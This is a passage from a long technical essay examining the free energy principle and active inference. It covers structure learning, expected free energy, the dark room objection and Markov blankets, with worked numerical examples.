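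The proof counts the values of one variable, but a model with several variables is also less likely to run out of hypotheses, because it can represent combinations of values. Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations. Such a model is more likely to lack a variable it needs. If none of its variables concerns the length of a bird's neck or the sound of its call, ducks and geese may produce the same combination, and the unused combinations won't help tell them apart. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their agent's slots and list of observable features are both fixed, and they say that later versions should learn both.

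Building in more category slots also has a drawback. In the simulations, model reduction did moderately well when the agent had only a few surplus categories to remove, and worse when it had many.

The proof therefore counts against a particular hypothesis space but not against the objective. With more slots or features, the agent could still minimise the same free energy. Advocates who use this defence must concede that the objective operates on a set of structures that came from somewhere else.

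### Ten ways to change a structure

Rutar and colleagues define "structure learning proper" as any change from one generative model to another that Bayesian parameter updating alone cannot explain. They treat a model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows between variables show causal influence, and list ten minimal changes to it.

| Change | Their example | A condition they suggest |
|---|---|---|
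| Add a variable | A child learns that bacteria exist | An observation is new to every existing variable |
| Remove a variable | A child stops believing in Santa Claus | Its probability falls below a threshold |
| Merge two variables | Physicists identify temperature with energy | Both have the same relations to everything else |
| Split a variable | Psychologists separate sex from gender | Groups of its values relate differently to other variables |
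| Add a causal connection | Students learn that unstable air causes thunder | The data become stably and sizeably more probable |
| Remove a causal connection | Someone decides that watering doesn't affect an aloe's colour | The gain in fit isn't worth the complexity |
| Add a value | A headmaster learns that a fist bump is a greeting | A new value explains an observation better |
| Remove a value | Someone forgets a wrongly learned word | Its weight decays to zero through disuse |
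| Merge two values | A listener decides that two sounds are both "r" | The two predict nearly the same observations |
| Split a value | A culture starts to distinguish blue from green | Its instances vary too much |

They offer the conditions only as illustrations and want researchers to find out which ones hold in people. Several are close to what free energy already measures. For instance, removing a connection when it improves the fit too little to justify its complexity requires comparing accuracy with complexity. Free energy could therefore be used to decide whether to accept many of these changes once some process had proposed them.

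Splitting a value is much harder to propose than merging two. To merge two values, an agent adds their probabilities and averages their predictions, weighting each by its probability, so there is only one possible result. A split has many possible results, because any two values that would merge back into the original are allowed. Suppose an agent has recorded that 40% of gucks honk and 40% have long necks. The same birds may have both traits, in which case they are geese. Or the traits may be unrelated, in which case 16% of the birds have both and there is only one kind of bird. An agent that stored only the two percentages can't tell which is true. It has to observe more birds, and it has to think of checking whether honking and long necks go together.

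### Models with no fixed number of parts

Defenders can reply that Bayesian nonparametric models set no upper limit on the number of categories. Lancelot Da Costa makes this reply to a later paper by Rutar and others in a signed review, published in PLOS ONE's *Peer Review History*. He says that such models may need a prior over infinitely large models, but that this isn't a problem in theory or in computation.

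A common prior of this kind is the Chinese restaurant process. After an agent has sorted n animals, the prior probability that the next one belongs to a particular category is proportional to the number already in it. The prior probability of a new category is

α / (n + α)

where α is a positive number chosen in advance. If α is 1, the agent should expect about 2.9 categories after ten animals, 7.5 after a thousand and 14.4 after a million. The number keeps growing, but ever more slowly.

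The animal in the earlier example matches a learned category on one feature out of three, which makes its features over fifty times as probable under an empty category. If α is 1 and the agent has seen 20 animals, all in the learned category, the odds are 2.6 to one that the new animal belongs to a new category. If the agent has seen 100, the odds are 1.9 to one that the new animal is an unusual member of the learned category. The proof's assumption fails because the agent never runs out of categories.

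Smith and colleagues call their scheme a bounded form of the same approach. They keep the limit because their agent learns through simple changes in the strength of connections, whereas it is less clear how a brain could implement an unlimited supply of categories. Their scheme predicts that the cortex contains columns of neurons reserved for new concepts. They know of no direct evidence for such columns, but they mention "silent" synapses, which can stay inactive into adulthood until new learning activates them.

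Rutar and colleagues give two reasons why nonparametric models don't meet their challenge. One is that, to their knowledge, these models can't discover new variables or add and remove causal connections. This seems mistaken. In *A Non-Parametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Hidden Causes* (2006), Wood, Griffiths and Ghahramani described a model that infers the number of hidden causes, with no upper limit, and which observations each one influences.

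Their other reason is more serious than the pigeonhole proof because it concerns the objective. Nonparametric models change when the change makes observations more probable, but people might change their concepts for other reasons. Kwisthout, one of the critics, suggested in 2013 that people judge an explanation by how informative it is as well as how probable. If people regularly adopted concepts that lowered the evidence for their model, free energy would be the wrong account of how they change its structure. Rutar and colleagues give no example of people doing this. Advocates could also answer that some of their programs already favour informative structures, because they base the prior on expected free energy.

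### Spaces too large to list

Da Costa's review also mentions a second approach, in which people learn by Bayesian inference over a huge space of possible models, often written as short computer programs. A grammar for building these programs defines the whole space, so nobody has to list them.

This reply blurs the distinction that Rutar and colleagues draw. Their ten changes define such a space, because adding variables, values and connections one at a time can produce any finite network of discrete variables. One could give every network a prior probability that halves with each bit needed to describe it. A 20-bit network would then have a prior probability of about one in a million, a penalty of 13.9 nats. In principle, every instance of "structure learning proper" would be a shift of belief within one fixed space, and a single free energy would cover them all.

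But no agent could hold beliefs about every member of that space. There are 25 possible causal networks without loops for three variables, 29,281 for five, and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that scored a billion networks a second would need more than 130 years to score all the ten-variable ones. A real agent can try only a tiny fraction of them, so which networks it finds depends heavily on the rule it uses to pick the next one to try.

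Da Costa and colleagues survey rules for proposing new structures. Some methods add or remove parts at random, then decide whether to keep the result. Others train a neural network to build structures step by step. They also sketch an "Octopus search", which keeps several candidate structures at once, learns which structures tend to have similar scores, and uses expected free energy to choose the next one to examine. The objective would then at least partly determine which structures are proposed. But the search needs an initial estimate of which structures are similar, and they report that the usual measures of difference between models don't provide one. Those measures treat models with different variables as infinitely far apart, even if the only difference is one added variable.

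In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (December 2025), Friston and colleagues call the specification of the model space "an outstanding issue". Their work was inspired by ARC-AGI-3, a challenge in which a player has to discover the rule of an unfamiliar game without any prior information. They describe their agent as a partial solution, because it already knows everything about its three-ball puzzle except which of 81 rules governs the feedback. They also mention rules outside the 81, such as one under which an answer counts only while the agent is looking at the starting point. If that had been the true rule, the agent could not have found it, whatever observations it chose.

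Evolution may have supplied the structures an animal starts with. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) presents natural selection as a slow form of structure learning that shapes the class of models available to an organism. For machines, it describes an ideal in which designers specify only what a robot should achieve and the robot learns the detailed structure itself. Natural selection can explain why infants are ready to learn about objects and faces, but it doesn't explain how physicists came up with the concept of the neutrino.

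In *Processing Fluency and Predictive Processing*, Servajean and Wiese (2024) argue that a brain could infer from how easily it processes things that its model needs a new structure. They also speculate about how this might trigger the change. Such a signal would indicate when to look for a new structure, but the brain would still have to find one.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science call this difficulty the problem of new theories. Bayes' rule requires the probabilities of all possibilities to add up to one. A scientist can meet this requirement by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", to the known theories, but it is hard to say how probable any data would be if some unknown theory were true.

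Suppose that, before the twenty tosses, a reasoner gives the fair coin and model B a probability of 45% each and keeps 10% for the catch-all. After ten heads in a row and then ten tails, Bayes' rule ranks the fair coin ahead of B, but to update the catch-all, the reasoner must assign the sequence a probability under it. If the catch-all treats every sequence as equally likely, much as a spare slot treats every combination of features, it assigns the same probability as the fair coin does. Its probability relative to the fair coin would then never change, however strange the sequence looked. Spare slots work for unfamiliar animals because the known categories make definite predictions that can fail.

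Once someone thinks of the swapped coin, that theory needs a prior probability. Its evidence is about 560 times the fair coin's. John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) discusses "shaving off" some of the catch-all's probability and giving it to the new theory. If the swapped coin receives a tenth of the catch-all's share, it leads the fair coin by 12 to one, and if it receives the whole share, by 124 to one. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much to transfer, so the reasoner has to decide after seeing the data. Earman also worried that each successive theory would get a smaller prior. If each took half of what remained of the catch-all's 10%, the tenth theory would start at about one in ten thousand. He concluded that new theories can change people's beliefs in ways that Bayes' rule doesn't describe.

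In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), P. Kyle Stanford argued from history that the catch-all deserves a large share. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of without conceiving of the one that later replaced it. Darwin, for example, proposed that every part of the body sheds particles that carry its traits to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

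Earman's and Stanford's arguments apply to every method that ranks theories, so they give no reason to prefer another method to free energy. But they limit what a low free energy can establish. A brain or a program may find one structure millions of times more probable than any other it has tried and still have missed a much better one.

### How hard the search can be

In *Computational Resource Demands of a Predictive Bayesian Brain* (2020), Johan Kwisthout and Iris van Rooij, two of Rutar's co-authors, showed that each key step of predictive processing can involve an intractable problem when the generative model is rich enough. A problem is intractable, roughly, if any method that solves every case needs time that grows explosively with the size of the case. Chickering had proved in 1996 that finding the network structure with the highest Bayesian score is NP-hard, even when no variable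 may have more than two direct causes. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems are intractable.

If they are right, no brain or machine can quickly find the best structure for every possible data set. Even approximating the correct probabilities is NP-hard for unrestricted models, so approximation doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

But these results concern the worst cases of the general problem. A brain might use only models that are easy to search. For example, fast methods can find the best network when each variable has at most one direct cause. A brain might also keep improving its model without ever finding the best one, which is all that most advocates of free energy minimisation need. Every theory on which the brain performs Bayesian inference over rich models faces the same difficulty, whatever its objective. The results make it more urgent to specify which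 restricted models the brain uses, since otherwise a theory's advocates haven't shown that a brain could do what the theory describes.

### Looking for the two kinds of learning in people

If people learn structure and adjust parameters by different processes, an experiment might be able to distinguish the two. Rutar, Colizoli and colleagues tested 30 adults on a guessing task in *Differentiating between Bayesian parameter learning and structure learning* (2023). On each trial, a participant saw a square or a diamond, guessed whether a striped patch would tilt left or right, and then saw the patch. A tone accompanied the shape on half the trials.

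For the first 200 trials, the shape predicted the tilt 80% of the time and the tone was irrelevant. For the next 200, the relationship between shape and tilt reversed, but only on trials with a tone. The experimenters told participants that the rule would change without saying how. They expected gradual improvement in the first phase, as people adjusted the parameters of a simple model. In the second phase, they expected a sudden jump when people realised that the tone now mattered and changed the structure of their model. They also measured participants' pupils after each patch appeared, because earlier studies had found that pupils widen more when feedback is more informative.

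The experimenters fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the trials with a tone, and compared how many trials the rise took in each phase. The phases clearly differed, with a Bayes factor of 17,300 for accuracy and 930 for pupil size, but people learned more abruptly in the first phase than in the second, the opposite of the prediction. Pupil responses on the more frequent pairings shrank on average during the first phase, as expected, but grew during the second, and individuals varied a great deal.

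The experimenters suggest that participants built several models from scratch in the first phase, which would be structure learning, and then adjusted the parameters of one of them in the second. They say that this needs further testing, but conclude that the data show a qualitative difference between the two kinds of learning. That conclusion is too strong, because the Bayes factors only compare a difference between the phases with no difference, and the phases differed in other ways, including their order and how tired people were.

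A learner that never changes its structure could produce the same pattern. Suppose it counts how often each combination of shape and tone precedes each tilt. A square with a tone appears on about 50 trials per phase, so after the first phase the counts might be 40 for left and 10 for right. Right becomes the usual outcome in the second phase, but the counts would take about 50 more trials to become equal. This learner would pick up the first rule within a few trials and the second only slowly. The participants adapted faster, but a learner that gave less weight to older trials could also adapt faster.

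Karl Friston, one of the study's two reviewers, objected to both its terminology and its design. In the preprint, *Differentiating Bayesian model updating and model revision* (2022), "updating" meant changing parameters and "revision" meant changing structure. In his review, as recorded by PLOS ONE, Friston complained that "updating" already refers to any Bayesian change of belief. His proposed replacement text reversed the two terms, using "revision" for parameters and "updating" for structure. The published paper uses "parameter learning" and "structure learning" instead. Friston also doubted the preprint's assumption that pupil size measures prediction error, and he thought both phases would involve some structure learning.

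For a future version, the experimenters propose a practice session with all the cues, and a second phase that depends on a cue missing from the first phase. This would make it harder for people to reuse an existing model. But they would have already seen the cue in practice, so they would only have to connect a familiar variable to the outcome, which is much easier than thinking of one they have never been shown.

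## What action adds to the objective

The volunteers who guessed the tilt of striped patches saw only what the experimenters showed them. Outside the laboratory, people and animals choose much of their own data. Free energy scores beliefs about observations already made, but an agent has to act before it knows what it will observe. Active inference therefore adds another quantity, expected free energy. Whether there is still a single objective depends on how the two quantities are related.

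### Scoring an observation before it arrives

Let π be a plan, x the observation it will lead to and s the hidden state behind that observation. The agent's model supplies a prediction, q(x, s | π). The agent also needs goals, which active inference writes as a probability distribution c(x) that is high for the outcomes the agent wants. The expected free energy of the plan is

G(π) = Σ q(x, s | π) [ ln q(s | π) − ln q(s | x, π) − ln c(x) ]

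where q(s | x, π) is the belief the agent would hold after seeing x. Lower scores are better. Grouping the first two terms gives

G(π) = − Σ q(x | π) ln c(x) − Σ q(x | π) KL( q(s | x, π) ‖ q(s | π) )

The first sum, with its minus sign, is the agent's expected surprise at the outcomes, measured against its preferences. It is low when the plan has high expected value. The second sum is the expected information gain, or how far the agent expects the observation to move its beliefs.

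By Bayes' rule, q(s | x, π) / q(s | π) equals p(x | s, π) / q(x | π). Substituting this into the definition gives the other common form:

G(π) = KL( q(x | π) ‖ c(x) ) + Σ q(s | π) H[ p(x | s, π) ]

The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent knew the state.

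Suppose the cat's owner wants to hear purring, and c assigns 0.8 to a purr and 0.2 to a meow. The cat is in the kitchen with probability 0.6. If the owner listens quietly, the cat makes sounds at the rates in the tally. Soothing music makes it purr 80% of the time in either room. Rattling a box of treats always makes it meow in the kitchen and purr in the bedroom.

| Plan | Expected surprise | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
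|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Play music | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rattle the treats | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |

Music produces exactly the mixture of sounds the owner wants, but it doesn't indicate where the cat is. Rattling will probably produce a meow, but it has the lowest G because it reveals where the cat is. G counts a nat of information the same as a nat of preference, so the choice depends on how strong the preferences are. If c gave a purr probability 0.99, music would have the lower G, at 0.93 against 2.09 for rattling.

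### Why it is not free energy averaged over the future

It would be natural to suppose that G is the free energy the agent expects to have once the observation is in. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that it isn't. Ordinary free energy compares the belief held after an observation with the model. Carrying this over to an unknown future observation gives what they call the free energy of the future:

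FEF(π) = Σ q(x, s | π) [ ln q(s | x, π) − ln c(x, s) ]

Here c(x, s) is a version of the model biased towards preferred outcomes. Expected free energy, G, uses the belief before the observation, ln q(s | π), where the FEF uses the belief after it, ln q(s | x, π). As a result, G equals the FEF minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the reward for exploring was added to the formula and does not follow from minimising free energy.

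They also say that an agent minimising FEF would avoid information, because information gain appears in FEF as complexity, which raises FEF. This depends on how one writes the biased model. In the cat example, the preferences apply only to sounds, and c(x, s) is c(x) q(s | x, π). Any rise in complexity is then matched by an equal rise in accuracy, and FEF equals the expected surprise. An owner who minimised it would play music out of indifference to where the cat is, not aversion to finding out. Averaging free energy over the future gives no reason to explore in either case.

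The bound also changes direction. FEF is never lower than the expected surprise, but G is lower than it by the information gain if the agent's beliefs after the observation are accurate. Reducing G may therefore increase the surprise. Rattling the treats, for example, has the lowest G in the table and the highest expected surprise. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) states that expected free energy is an upper bound on surprise, but this is the surprise of the agent's own future states, not of the outcomes it observes.

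### Attempts to restore one functional

Before this criticism, advocates had an argument for G, which Parr and Friston (2019) put as a reductio in *Generalised free energy and active inference*. If a creature that minimises free energy did not expect its own plans to minimise free energy, it would pursue plans that don't, and so would not minimise free energy. The argument may show that the creature must expect to minimise some free energy of the future. As Millidge and colleagues point out, it doesn't show which one, and FEF fits the description at least as well as G.

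Parr and Friston were themselves uneasy about using one quantity for beliefs and another for plans. Their generalised free energy treats future observations as hidden states until they occur, so a single functional covers both past and future. This functional reduces to ordinary free energy for the past.

The information term comes from how Parr and Friston calculate the entropies. They average over the joint distribution of future states and outcomes, but calculate the entropy of each separately, as if the two were independent. The result is the ordinary free energy of the joint distribution minus the mutual information between states and outcomes. They note that treating states and outcomes as independent throughout would give the equations of standard variational inference with missing data, and the epistemic part would disappear. There is a single functional, but its definition already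 contains the subtraction that Millidge and colleagues had found in G.

Generalised free energy makes preferences part of the generative model, so they distort beliefs about the future. Parr and Friston simulated an agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere that shows which arm. Agents using either expected or generalised free energy went to the cue first. But at the start, the agent using expected free energy believed it would stay at the cue, while the one using generalised free energy already believed it would finish in an arm that might hold the reward. Parr and Friston compare this with human optimism. They also say that the preferences can no longer be read as model evidence, which matters for anyone who hoped that acting and selecting models would maximise the same quantity.

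Millidge and colleagues proposed a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence from the predicted joint distribution of states and outcomes to the preferred one. It does reduce to ordinary free energy once the observation is known. Their formula contains the same information term as G, so they say that agents using either one will explore in exactly the same way. That seems wrong when the preferences concern observations alone, because the other term in their formula then grows by the same amount as the information gain, and the two cancel, leaving only the risk. For the cat's owner the scores are 0.22 for listening, 0 for music and 0.38 for rattling, so the owner plays music.

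Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, instead ask which version of G is the basic one. They keep the agent's forecast separate from its target and compare four published formulas. If they start from risk over observations plus ambiguity, the form derived above, they can recover the other three, two of them only as upper bounds, but they know of no rigorous justification for starting there. Starting from risk over hidden states plus ambiguity does have a justification, but they can then recover only one other formula, and it isn't the one with information gain.

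Moving between the two starting points also restricts what an agent can want. In an example from Champion and colleagues, a sensor reports each of two states correctly 60% of the time, and the agent wants one reading 80% of the time. To match this, it would have to want the two states with impossible probabilities, 2 and −1. Similarly, when the cat's owner just listens, the chance of a purr is one third if the cat is in the kitchen and three quarters if it is in the bedroom, so no preference about rooms can correspond to wanting a purr 80% of the time. Champion and colleagues add that programs can work well with either kind of preference, as long as nobody assumes the two are interchangeable.

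Friston and others have tried to derive G from physics. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls it "a fairly universal objective function" for the paths a system is likely to take. The derivation assumes that random fluctuations are negligible and that observations reveal states almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any ambiguity. Champion and colleagues accept that the formulas coincide under these conditions. Modellers keep the ambiguity term for systems that don't meet these conditions, so that their agents will seek out clear observations. This is a sensible design, but it doesn't follow from the derivation.

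### Priors that depend on the beliefs they shape

The latest derivations keep the free energy formula but change the model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, multiply the generative model by the agent's preferences and by factors they call epistemic priors. One of these priors makes a future observation more probable in proportion to e^KL, where the KL divergence measures how far the observation would shift the agent's beliefs about an unknown parameter. The ordinary variational free energy of the enlarged model then equals the average of G over plans, plus a complexity term and a constant.

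In a T-maze, the epistemic priors led the agent to seek information, as intended. With them, it visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. Without them, it never visited the cue and found the reward 48% of the time. In a larger task that involved finding a key and unlocking a door, agents succeeded 89% of the time with or without the priors, provided that the agent without them had a separate correction for planning. The key and door came into view as the agents moved around, so they had little to gain from seeking information for its own sake.

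These priors are unusual because they change with q, the distribution the agent is adjusting. If the cat's room is the unknown parameter, an owner who gives the kitchen a probability of 0.6 has a factor of 2.5 for hearing a purr after rattling the treats, since the purr would raise the bedroom's probability from 0.4 to 1. For an owner who already knows the room, the factor is 1. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and describe the solution as a fixed point at which the beliefs and the priors agree. Their programs reliably found such points. But when the model shifts with q, a fall in free energy no longer means that q has moved closer to the posterior of any one model. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, says that G is "not a VFE against any fixed model".

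*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the enlarged model's free energy is the free energy of the model with preferences alone plus a set of entropy terms. Each future step adds twice the entropy of the observation given the state and parameters, minus both the entropy of the observation given the state alone and the entropy of the next state given the previous state and action.

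Even this is not enough for good planning. Ordinary inference finds the actions that would be probable if the goal had been reached, so someone who assumes they will end up rich may infer that they should buy a lottery ticket. In 2024, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues introduced another entropy term that stops the agent from counting on luck. In the task with the key and the door, removing both this term and the epistemic priors reduced success from 89% to 4%. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) similarly treats all kinds of planning as sharing one free energy and differing in the corrections they add to it. These corrections determine whether the agent explores, and the shared free energy does not specify which ones to use, though this can still be called a single objective.

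Waldeck found a further conflict between learning and planning. Programs that learn tables of probabilities usually treat parameters and states as independent under q, because the updates are then simple counts. But an imagined observation then cannot change beliefs about the parameters, so the expected information gain about them is always zero. To avoid this, Waldeck gave each future step its own copy of the parameters, frozen at the agent's current beliefs. The agent then reached its goal in every episode of two grid tasks where only a planner that learned the model could find the safe route. However, information doesn't pass between the copies, so the agent expects to learn as much from its second look at something as from its first. It also has to rebuild the objective after every real step.

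### Free energy in inference and free energy in decisions

Once an agent has computed G for every plan, active inference turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The cat's owner would rattle the treats with probability 0.40, play music with probability 0.35 and listen with probability 0.25. Choosing the worst plan a quarter of the time is odd, and it has two quite different explanations.

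Gottwald and Braun argue that the literature on intelligent agents uses the name for two notions. In one of them, free energy measures how far an agent's beliefs and plans are from a reference model. Active inference belongs here, and on this reading the probabilities are the agent's beliefs about what it will do. In the other, free energy is a compromise between doing well and the cost of working out how. A decision-maker with limited resources starts from default habits p₀(a) and chooses the distribution over actions q(a) that maximises

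Σ q(a) U(a) − (1/β) KL( q(a) ‖ p₀(a) )

where U is utility and β says how cheap it is to depart from the habits. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to p₀(a) e^(βU(a)). With U set to −G, even habits and β equal to 1, it reproduces the owner's probabilities. With β at 10, the owner rattles the treats 76% of the time.

The formulas for inference and decision-making have the same form, but their solutions differ once the limits are removed. A reasoner who can use any q reaches the exact posterior, which usually leaves some uncertainty. A decision-maker whose deliberation uses no resources has an infinite β and always takes the best action. The KL term in the decision formula represents a real use of resources, and β has to be measured. In inference, Bayes' rule fixes the weight of the complexity term at one, and the term need not correspond to any use of resources.

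The distinction matters for model selection because variational free energy has no term for memory and time. The decision formula could supply one, and so could explain why structure-learning programs commit to one model. Using it would add a separate theory of resource use, with its own free parameter, to the theory of inference.

### Expected free energy as a reason to prefer a structure

So far G has been used only to choose actions, but the program that learned styles of handwriting also uses it to choose structures. Friston and colleagues treat model selection as an action and give each model a prior probability proportional to e^(−G). For a model rather than a plan, −G is the mutual information between the model's states and the observations they generate, plus the average log preference for those observations. Without preferences, the prior favours precise mappings, in which each state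 leads to a definite observation and different states lead to different ones.

This can favour one model over another even when no data could distinguish them. For example, one model treats a coin as fair, while another has a hidden switch that is equally likely to be up or down at each toss and completely determines the result. Both give every sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1024. The mutual information is zero for the fair coin and ln 2 for the switch, so the prior favours the switch by two to one. For a fair die and a six-way switch, the odds are six to one. The evidence would include a penalty for the extra parameters if the program had to learn how the switch works, but when that is specified in advance, nothing offsets the preference for a hidden cause that does not improve the predictions.

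The prior is stranger when the agent has preferences. Suppose an agent prefers heads, with c assigning heads a probability of 0.8, and is comparing a model of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time with a model of one that lands tails 80% of the time. Neither model has hidden states, so the mutual information is zero for both. The heads model still starts with odds of 2.3 to one in its favour, because it predicts the outcome the agent prefers.

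Selection by this rule depends on something besides evidence. That alone is no objection, since every Bayesian comparison needs a prior, and a preference for precise mappings would be reasonable if most causes in the world have definite effects. The preference also gives only a limited advantage, because mutual information can't exceed the log of the number of possible observations, while differences in evidence can grow with each new observation. Evidence can therefore outweigh the preference, but only if the program adds the two scores together. The handwriting algorithm doesn't add them, so no amount of evidence can outweigh its prior.

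The three-ball agent uses expected free energy in a less troubling way, to pick observations that should tell its candidate rules apart. This doesn't bias the comparison if the agent decides where to look using only what it has already seen, because the probability of its choice is then the same under every rule and cancels from the Bayes factor. Statisticians have long designed experiments on this principle. The agent still selects a rule based on evidence, and expected free energy affects only how soon it has enough.

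### The dark room

An old objection to the idea that living things minimise surprise is that they should then find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise is always relative to a model, and that an organism embodies a model of the kind of life it leads. A creature that expects light, food and company will find an endless stay in a dark room very surprising. An animal adapted to caves might not, and such animals do live in the dark.

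The reply is right about surprise, but it works only if the creature's expectations don't change. If a creature's model gives each hour a fixed 10% chance of being dark, a hundred hours of darkness are far more surprising than a hundred ordinary hours, ten of them dark. Aаnother creature might instead learn the rate, starting from counts of 1 for dark and 9 for light, which also give a 10% chance of darkness at first. The table gives the total surprise in nats for each case.

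| A hundred hours | Fixed expectation | Learned expectation |
|---|---|---|
| All dark | 230 | 29 |
| Ten dark and ninety light | 33 | 34 |

By the end of the learning creature's stay in the dark room, another dark hour would carry 0.09 nats of surprise and an hour of daylight would carry 2.50, so the creature has a reason to stay. The "model" in the 2012 reply therefore can't be the one that experience revises. It has to include something closer to the preferences c(x), which represent what the creature needs rather than what it has recently seen.

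Expected free energy handles the dark room better than plain surprise does, because it also takes into account how much information the creature expects to gain, and a room that is certain to be dark offers none. If the creature had no preferences, the room would be one of the worst places to be as long as the creature thought there was something to discover outside.

### When both the data and the model can change

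Model selection ordinarily compares models on the same data. A model that predicts a coin will always land heads has a free energy of zero after ten tosses of a two-headed coin, and a fair-coin model has a free energy of 6.93 nats after ten tosses of a fair coin. The lower value does not show that the first model is better, because the data are different. An agent that can change its data and its model together can ignore this rule. It can shut itself in the dark, adopt a model that predicts constant darkness, and keep its surprise at zero from then on.

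The agent's memory gives some protection, because a model of permanent darkness has zero evidence if the agent has ever seen daylight and counts that observation. But a model in which the world went dark permanently when the door closed fits both the past and the future, much as the swapped-coin model fitted ten heads followed by ten tails.

Curiosity keeps the agent from staying in a dark room only while the agent gives other models some probability. Once it is certain that every door leads to another dark room, it expects to learn nothing by opening one. An agent therefore keeps some reason to explore if it maintains a distribution over structures, and loses that reason if it commits to a single structure, as the three-ball agent does.

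The body is a stronger obstacle, because an animal still gets hungry in a closed room. Hunger would be surprising under a model that predicts a full stomach. But an animal that can revise that prediction could get used to hunger, as it did to darkness, and starve with little surprise.

Exempting some expectations from revision rules out the trivial solution. The creature must go on expecting to be fed however long it has been hungry, and must treat the difference between what it expects and what happens as a reason to act. In most active inference programs, the designer arranges this by specifying c(x) and keeping it fixed. Minimising free energy can't keep it fixed, because changing c(x) to match whatever happens would lower free energy further. Champion and colleagues mention that some modellers let agents learn their preferences from experience. If an agent learned them by counting the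 hours it spent in each state, with nothing else held fixed, it would come to prefer the dark.

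## Whose model is being selected

For an animal to keep expecting food through a long hunger, something other than its own free energy has to maintain that expectation. The obvious candidate is natural selection, since animals that got used to starving left few descendants. But natural selection, the animal, and the scientists who compare models of the animal are three different selectors. Writers on the free energy principle use one formula for all three and often switch between them without saying so.

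| Claim | Who holds q | The data | What does the selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist compares models of a system | The scientist, or a computer program | Measurements of the system | A ranking by evidence |
| An organism compares models of its world | The organism, presumably in its nervous system | The states of its senses | Some process that changes the organism's own model |
| Evolution selects organisms that are themselves models | No individual: q is the mix of types in the population | The conditions that each generation meets | Differences in survival and reproduction |

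Any of these claims could be true while the other two are false.

### A scientist's model of an organism's model

Neuroscientists often study the brain by building what *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) calls "models of models". In one of its examples, Parr and colleagues recorded people's eye movements and the magnetic fields of their brains, and used the data to choose between several generative models that people might be using to decide where to look. This involves two models, the one in the researchers' software and the one they attribute to the person.

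The model that best explains the data can differ from the model that best explains a person's behaviour. Suppose someone watches the ten coin tosses with eight heads, then guesses ten more tosses without seeing them, guessing heads as often as they expect heads. A user of model A, the fair coin, guesses heads half the time, while a user of model B, the coin of unknown bias, guesses heads three quarters of the time. If the person guesses five heads and five tails, the guesses favour a user of model A by 4.2 to one, although the tosses they watched favour model B by 2.07 to one. Both comparisons are correct, because the tosses are evidence about the coin and the guesses are evidence about which model the person uses.

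When researchers use free energy to choose between dynamic causal models of the brain, they are the ones scoring the models. Penny's finding that free energy works well for choosing among these models is a good reason for statisticians to use it, but it is not evidence that brains use it.

### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

Advocates connect the scientist's model to the organism through the Markov blanket, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables such that, once you know their values, learning anything outside the set won't help you predict the variable.

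Bruineberg and colleagues adapt Pearl's example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours may phone if they hear it. The blanket of "movement" contains its causes (burglar and cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). The surge belongs there because, if the alarm has gone off, ruling out a surge makes movement more likely. The phone calls are outside the blanket because, once you know whether the alarm went off, they add no information about movement.

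In a 2013 paper, *Life as We Know It*, Friston used blankets to find the edges of living things. He simulated particles moving in a fluid under short-range forces and recorded in a table which particles affected each other electrochemically, and in which direction. He labelled the eight most densely connected particles "internal" and used the table to find their blanket. He called blanket particles "sensory" if external particles affected them, and called the rest "active". In the simulation, the blanket particles surrounded the eight internal ones like a cell membrane.

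Bruineberg and colleagues object that the modeller had made several of the decisions. The table left out the Newtonian forces in the simulation. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected, or a number other than eight, would have moved the boundary. Since the forces were short-range, the blanket could be expected to lie close around the particles it screened off.

"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" proposes separate names for two uses of Markov blankets. A Pearl blanket is part of a model, like a contour line on a map, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be part of the world, like a river. Pearl blankets go with a research programme called *inference with a model*, in which an organism uses a model to work out the state of its surroundings and a blanket at most shows which variables matter for the calculation. Friston blankets go with *inference within a model*, in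 which a scientist represents the organism and its surroundings together as one network and reads the organism's boundary from it.

The knee-jerk reflex shows what can go wrong with the second programme. Both a command from the brain and a doctor's hammer can make the spinal neurons fire. Since the hammer is another cause of the same effect, it belongs to the blanket of the brain's command, which makes it part of the patient's sensory surface. One could add the tendon and the sensory nerve to the network, so that the hammer no longer acts on the neurons directly. But then the location of the boundary depends on how detailed the network is. Scientists normally choose between networks by Bayesian model selection, so the organism's boundary would follow from the scientist's model comparison.

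### Replies to the distinction

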